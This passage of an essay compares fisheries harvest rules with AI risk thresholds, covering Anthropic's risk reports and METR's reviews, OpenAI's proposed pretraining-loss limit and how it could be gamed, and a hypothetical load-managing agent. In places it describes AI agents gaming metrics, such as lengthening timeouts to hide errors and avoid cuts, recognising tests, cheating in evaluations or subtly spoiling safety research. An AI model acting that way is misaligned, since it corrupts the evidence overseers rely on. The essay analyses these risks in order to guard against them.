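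Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it is to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report, which called the risk from automated research very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

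Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by the August report, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models now score so close to the top that the tests no longer show how much they have improved. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which Anthropic had updated since its previous report. As with mackerel and northern cod, a model's official status can therefore depend on when the threshold was last revised.

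Outsiders cannot easily check how AI developers handle uncertain limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

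The August report also contains something like a retrospective revision. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had left a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons had assumed more protection than there was, and Anthropic raised the rating.

### Would the tests have found a higher risk?

METR's most serious doubts concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently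 ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the methods behind the rating would have detected a higher risk.

This doubt greatly weakens the rating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only to about 8.6%. And if the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the rating will stop being reassuring as they improve.

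Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

A threshold restrains a developer only if crossing it has consequences. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Fishery managers also sometimes need to depart from their rules, but the southern bluefin tuna commission allows this only in exceptional circumstances. A developer that can decide its response after crossing a threshold is in the same position as the officials who renegotiated the northern cod quota every year.

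### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that all developers would share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests basing it on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard measure of prediction error is

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

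Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. OpenAI measures both on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. This means the probability that a model typically gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

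Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

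Nobody knows where the limit should be. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. In fishery terms, the proposal measures the state better but leaves the limit unknown. Pachocki's "limit" is closer to a trigger point, which people can choose without knowing exactly where harm begins.

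The speed of recent progress makes that choice harder. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Developers who needed six months to test a model and strengthen their safeguards would now have to act when the loss was 0.078 above the level they wanted to avoid, compared with 0.011 at the old rate. The trend comes from only 13 models, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

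### What the measure misses

Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a third model, o3, had roughly the same loss and scored 149.

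Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models became much more capable in that time, but a developer watching only the loss would have seen little sign of it. A cap on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models with public weights to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would move people and computers to the kinds of training that the cap doesn't restrict.

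Comparing losses between companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total error of 300. If one splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 360, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.83, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Developers can correct for this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead. But each company measures its loss on its own private code, so they would also need a shared set of test documents.

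Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would comply with any perplexity limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle with a company that trained for some other objective and happened to get a worse score. Researchers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when it was lifted or broken, much as a fleet might keep buying boats while its fishery was closed.

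Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because developers could start with an imperfect standard and amend it. That seems right if the cap is one measure among several, but on its own it would leave too much progress unrestrained. The proposal does not name a judge. A later essay by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, names no outside verifier either, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan's reply suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

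### A fourteen-day wait

Developers can also delay using a new model. Amodei announced an experiment at the end of November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay does not require agreement on how to measure capability, and it gives staff time to find faults before the model helps build its successor.

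A two-week wait is long enough to catch faults that appear quickly. If staff test the model throughout, a fault that appears once a day on average will almost certainly turn up, but one that appears once every 100 days has only about a 13% chance. If a model subtly spoiled safety research, there might be no sign of it until people relied on the results, which could take months.

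## How could these methods be applied to an AI system, and where does the comparison fail?

Suppose an AI agent manages the jobs that run on a shared online service, such as a company's database. Running more jobs gets more work done, but each job sends requests to the service, which breaks down if it gets too many per second. Nobody knows that limit exactly, and it changes as engineers modify the software and the data grow. The design below applies the fisheries methods to this hypothetical agent, using invented figures.

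### A cap for a service with an unknown breaking point

A server can stay overloaded after the surge in requests that caused the overload has ended. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. If a request got no answer within 9 seconds, the sender tried again, up to three times. When the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, a queue built up, and it had still not cleared 600 seconds after the load returned to 9.5. This server takes over 9 seconds to work through a queue of more than 90 requests, so by the time it reaches a request, the sender has given up and sent another. Cutting the load to 8 requests a second cleared the queue quickly.

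After a breakdown, a computing service may be unable to handle a load it carried safely before, much as a small catch can stop a depleted fish stock from recovering. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research that found 22 such failures at 11 organisations and attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to this kind of failure.

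Suppose the limit estimate is 1,000 requests a second, with σ = 0.2. The ICES buffer formula then gives a buffered limit of 1,000 × exp(−1.645 × 0.2) = 720. The load can grow by up to 5% a minute, as the agent adds jobs and running jobs become busier, and the agent's figures on load and errors are three minutes old. When the reported load is 622, the actual load may be 622 × 1.05³ = 720, so the agent has to keep the reported load at or below 622. If the true limit is 1,000, the buffer leaves 28% of the capacity unused and the delay another 10%.

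The agent can recover part of the second loss by counting the jobs it has just added. If running jobs can add only 2% a minute on their own, the unknown growth over three minutes is 6% instead of 16%, and the cap rises to 678. The rest of the example uses the simpler cap of 622.

If errors rise above a set level, the agent pauses half of the jobs at once, then restores the load by 5% a minute. The cut is this large because returning to the load of a few minutes earlier might not end a metastable failure. The next three readings will still reflect the service before the cut, so the agent should wait until it can see the cut's effect before acting again. If it responded to each of those readings, it would halve the load three more times, to 39. After a false alarm, the load takes about 18 minutes to return to the cap, and the service loses the equivalent of 6 minutes' work at the cap. One false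 alarm an hour would reduce output by about a tenth.

Some events should stop the agent from restoring the load by itself, such as a second cut within an hour or a reading outside the range in which engineers tested the rule. Fishery managers define exceptional circumstances similarly. After such an event, the load stays at half the cap until a person reviews the problem. If nobody responds for eight hours overnight, the service loses the equivalent of four hours of work at the full cap.

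The agent should not search for the limit on the live service. Engineers can build a copy, raise the load on it in small steps until it fails, and use the result to improve the estimate. Suppose the test has an error of 6% and the copy's limit differs from the real one by about 8%. Together these give σ = √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1, which raises the cap from 622 to 733. Repeating the test can remove the 6% error but not the 8% difference, so no number of tests on the same copy would justify a cap above 757. The tests require machines and time but don't reduce use of the live service. Each one can take a day or more to set up and run, as Alvaro and colleagues report.

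Engineers can then test the whole design in simulation with an estimator that is persistently wrong, as fishery scientists do with a harvest rule. The table shows the effect of limit estimates that are 20% too high. The chances of overload are for the case where the load grows as fast as it can during the delay.

| Limit estimate | Cap | Chance of overload, no bias | Chance of overload, 20% bias | Cap that allows for the bias |
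|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test (σ = 0.2) | 622 | 5% | 23% | 518 |
| After the test (σ = 0.1) | 733 | 5% | 57% | 611 |

The more precise estimate makes the bias more dangerous, because the engineers shrank the buffer to match the smaller random error while the bias stayed the same. If they cannot rule out such a bias, they have to lower the cap to 611, slightly below its value before testing.

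### When the limit drifts

The estimate also goes out of date. Suppose the limit changes at random by about 2% a day. Then n days after a test,

σ = √(0.1² + n × 0.02²)

The cap falls from 733 to 717 after a week, 677 after a month and 598 after 100 days. A weekly test therefore keeps most of the gain.

This formula works for random drift but not for a steady trend. If the limit falls by 1% a day because the database keeps growing, it reaches 740 after a month. The cap is then 677, but with load figures three minutes old, the real load could be 784, which is above the limit.

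Most safe-exploration algorithms don't account for either kind of drift. SafeOpt and its relatives assume that a safe action stays safe, as *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) points out. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, the designer supplies a maximum rate of change, and the learner subtracts that much from its safety margin at every step. In the earlier SafeOpt example, the learner had established that action 5 caused a harm of at most 0.7, and the limit was 1.0. If harm can rise by 0.05 a step, the learner can keep action 5 in its safe set for only six steps without a new measurement.

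If the safe set shrinks to nothing, the algorithm stops. Stopping is acceptable for a program that assigns jobs, but a drone in flight would need somewhere safe to land.

Li and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a simulated station with three gas compressors. TVSafeOpt wrongly classified 73.9% fewer unsafe settings as safe than SafeOpt did, but it covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region and had 74.9% more regret. In an artificial problem where the safe region moved back and forth, however, its regret was 77.3% lower, so allowing for drift does not always worsen performance. The safety guarantee depends on the assumed rate of change, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult to estimate.

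A designer could instead let the learner watch for a change and return to a backup policy when it detects one. Li and colleagues object that the trigger may not work reliably while conditions are changing. The load agent has the same problem because its warnings arrive late.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compares the speed of change with the speed at which the learner can adapt. The program forecasts how much its surroundings will change and divides this by the size of change from which it reliably recovered in training. If the ratio ρ is above 1, it lowers the highest risk it will accept:

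accepted risk = normal level − λ(ρ − 1)

For example, if the accepted risk is normally 0.5 and λ = 0.2, a forecast change 1.5 times as large as the learner can handle lowers the accepted risk to 0.4.

In a driving simulator, this mainly reduced violations just after traffic conditions changed. But the simulator was a poor test of forecasting. The program tried to predict traffic ten steps ahead, and conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the traffic it was predicting had almost nothing to do with the present traffic. The benefit may have come instead from driving more carefully in unusual traffic.

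*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) reports that under strong drift, fixed constraints led to fewer violations than no constraints, and adaptive constraints led to the fewest. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that fixed constraints may also become too conservative as conditions change. Fishing companies made the same complaint about the old limit for northern cod.

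### Earlier comparisons with environmental management

Several researchers have connected AI safety with environmental management, though they usually don't mention fish quotas. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) states that the problem of exploring without causing a catastrophe "directly translates" to finding policies that do not set off tipping points in the Earth system.

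Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recommend that AI regulators adopt adaptive management and a form of the precautionary principle. They argue that when a risk spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, while the losses from acting early often only add up. Suppose a fault doubles its reach every week. Waiting six weeks makes the damage 64 times as large, while the burden of six weeks of extra checks is only six times that of one week. The argument is sound for harms that spread this way, and Kolt and colleagues limit it to those harms. They also report the usual criticism, that precaution means losing the gains from a new technology. If the technology speeds up further research, those gains can compound too, and the losses from acting early would not simply add up.

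Kolt and colleagues also prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules, because nobody can anticipate every situation. The northern cod quotas are a reason to allow less discretion than that, since officials who were free to interpret the evidence each year cut the catch too slowly. A tested rule with a narrow exception for surprises seems better for the load agent, because engineers already know the main ways it can fail. A regulator facing capabilities that nobody foresaw may have to start with standards.

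Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, they argue that risk methods from nuclear power and aerospace are of limited use for advanced AI, because AI developers cannot specify the ways a system might fail as engineers in those industries can. This objection applies less to fisheries methods, because fishery scientists don't fully know how the ocean works either, so they test their rules in many possible versions of it.

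### Evidence that the actor can influence

An AI system may affect the evidence about its own limit, whereas fish do not try to influence surveys. In the load example, the service corresponds to the stock and the agent to the fleet. Suppose the agent can change how long senders wait before a request counts as failed. If it gets credit for completed work, it may learn that a longer wait keeps recorded errors low and so avoids cuts. The first sign of overload then disappears, and later estimates of the limit are too high. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, although AI agents do sometimes cheat deliberately in tests.

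The remedy is to give the assessment to a second program, run by different people, which measures load and errors with its own instruments, maintains the limit estimate and sets the cap. The agent can read the cap but cannot change it, the measurements or the timing of the tests. If the separation adds one minute of delay, the cap falls by about 5%, from 622 to 592.

Fisheries already partly separate the two. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) describes managers updating their projections with both landing statistics, which depend on the fleets, and independent scientific monitoring. The assessors of northern cod also had an independent survey, but they weakened this protection by averaging its results with the trawlers' catch rates.

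The problem is harder when the limit concerns the AI system's own capabilities, because the system is then also the thing being measured. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that models may recognise tests, and that developers may game the results, report them incompletely, or publicise successes and omit failures.

An outside assessor helps only if it can report what it finds. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment, but METR could still share its overall conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell that the published evidence is incomplete, but they cannot check the conclusions themselves.

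Developers could also use AI models as assessors, and many already do. Kolt and colleagues warn that this may create feedback loops. The assessor may also share the faults of the system it checks. If an agent and its assessor each miss 10% of problems independently, only 1% get past both. But if they come from the same model and miss the same problems, as many as 10% could get past both.

### Many harms and few precedents

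A harvest rule uses one number, the biomass, which is an incomplete measure even for fish. AI systems can do many kinds of harm, and each may have its own limit. Suppose a system has ten limits, each with a buffer that leaves a 5% chance of crossing it. If the errors are independent, the chance of crossing at least one is 40%. To bring that back to 5%, each buffer can leave only a 0.5% chance. With σ = 0.2, this lowers the permitted level from 72% to 60% of the estimated limit.

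That calculation covers only harms that somebody has listed, and it requires information about how the errors are related. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with 5 uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with 10 has 45 such pairs. Most current models assume no such correlations, which is seldom justified. Even a simple service may have more than one limit. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), some metastable failures do not appear as overload, so an agent that monitored only the load would miss them.

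The quantities that AI developers can measure are also less directly tied to harm than the size of a fish stock is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts a chemical spill, which leads directly to illness, with AI risks, which may be tied to what a model knows or can do. A depleted stock is the harm managers want to avoid, but a capable model causes harm only if someone misuses it or it acts badly. Jackson and colleagues observe that a benchmark can show that a capability exists without showing how likely or serious its misuse would be.

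Fishery scientists can estimate their buffers from hundreds of stocks, and the load agent's engineers can learn from past outages, but an AI catastrophe might have no precedent. Smaller incidents provide poor evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that incident records often do not show what an AI system contributed, and that as attackers adopt AI, it will become harder to find attacks made without it to compare against.

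AI systems may also fail together. Overfishing one stock usually leaves most others intact, but Kolt and colleagues warn that a defect in a widely used model can appear in every product built on it. If 100 companies ran the load agent and their estimates erred independently, about five services might be at risk at any time, but all 100 could fail at once if they used the same faulty estimator.

### What copying makes possible

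Software has a large advantage over a fish stock because engineers can copy it, break the copy and start again. A learner that must stay safe throughout, like the one Prajapat and colleagues designed, cannot pass through harmful actions to reach safe ones beyond them, but a tester can try those safe actions on a disposable copy.

Copies also allow fair comparisons, which took years on Australia's North West Shelf and are impossible for northern cod. Engineers can run ten copies of a service overnight, varying only the load between them. Mathematical models can also save time. Alvaro and colleagues found that models of at most three servers and queues could reproduce many metastable failures at a large cloud company, and that engineers could find the problems in hours rather than weeks.

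This advantage is greatest for technical limits, because a copy of a database behaves much like the original, apart from differences such as the 8% in the example. A copy of a chatbot lacks the original's millions of users, the people trying to misuse it and the other systems connected to it. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Capability that doubles in months

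A fish stock changes slowly compared with how quickly its managers can act. The productive stock in the earlier examples can grow by at most 40% a year. Developers of AI models face much faster change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

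At that rate, a buffer with the ICES default factor of 1.39 would last about seven weeks. If a developer took six months to build a new set of safety tests, the models it tested would have about three times the time horizon of the models it had planned for. Time horizon doesn't measure danger, so these models would not necessarily be three times as risky. But any limit that depends on capability will need frequent reassessment, which is easier because software can be tested quickly.

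*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is more than four months of progress at the current pace, so a developer who set a threshold in terms of time horizon could cross it that long before noticing. The doubling time could also change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.
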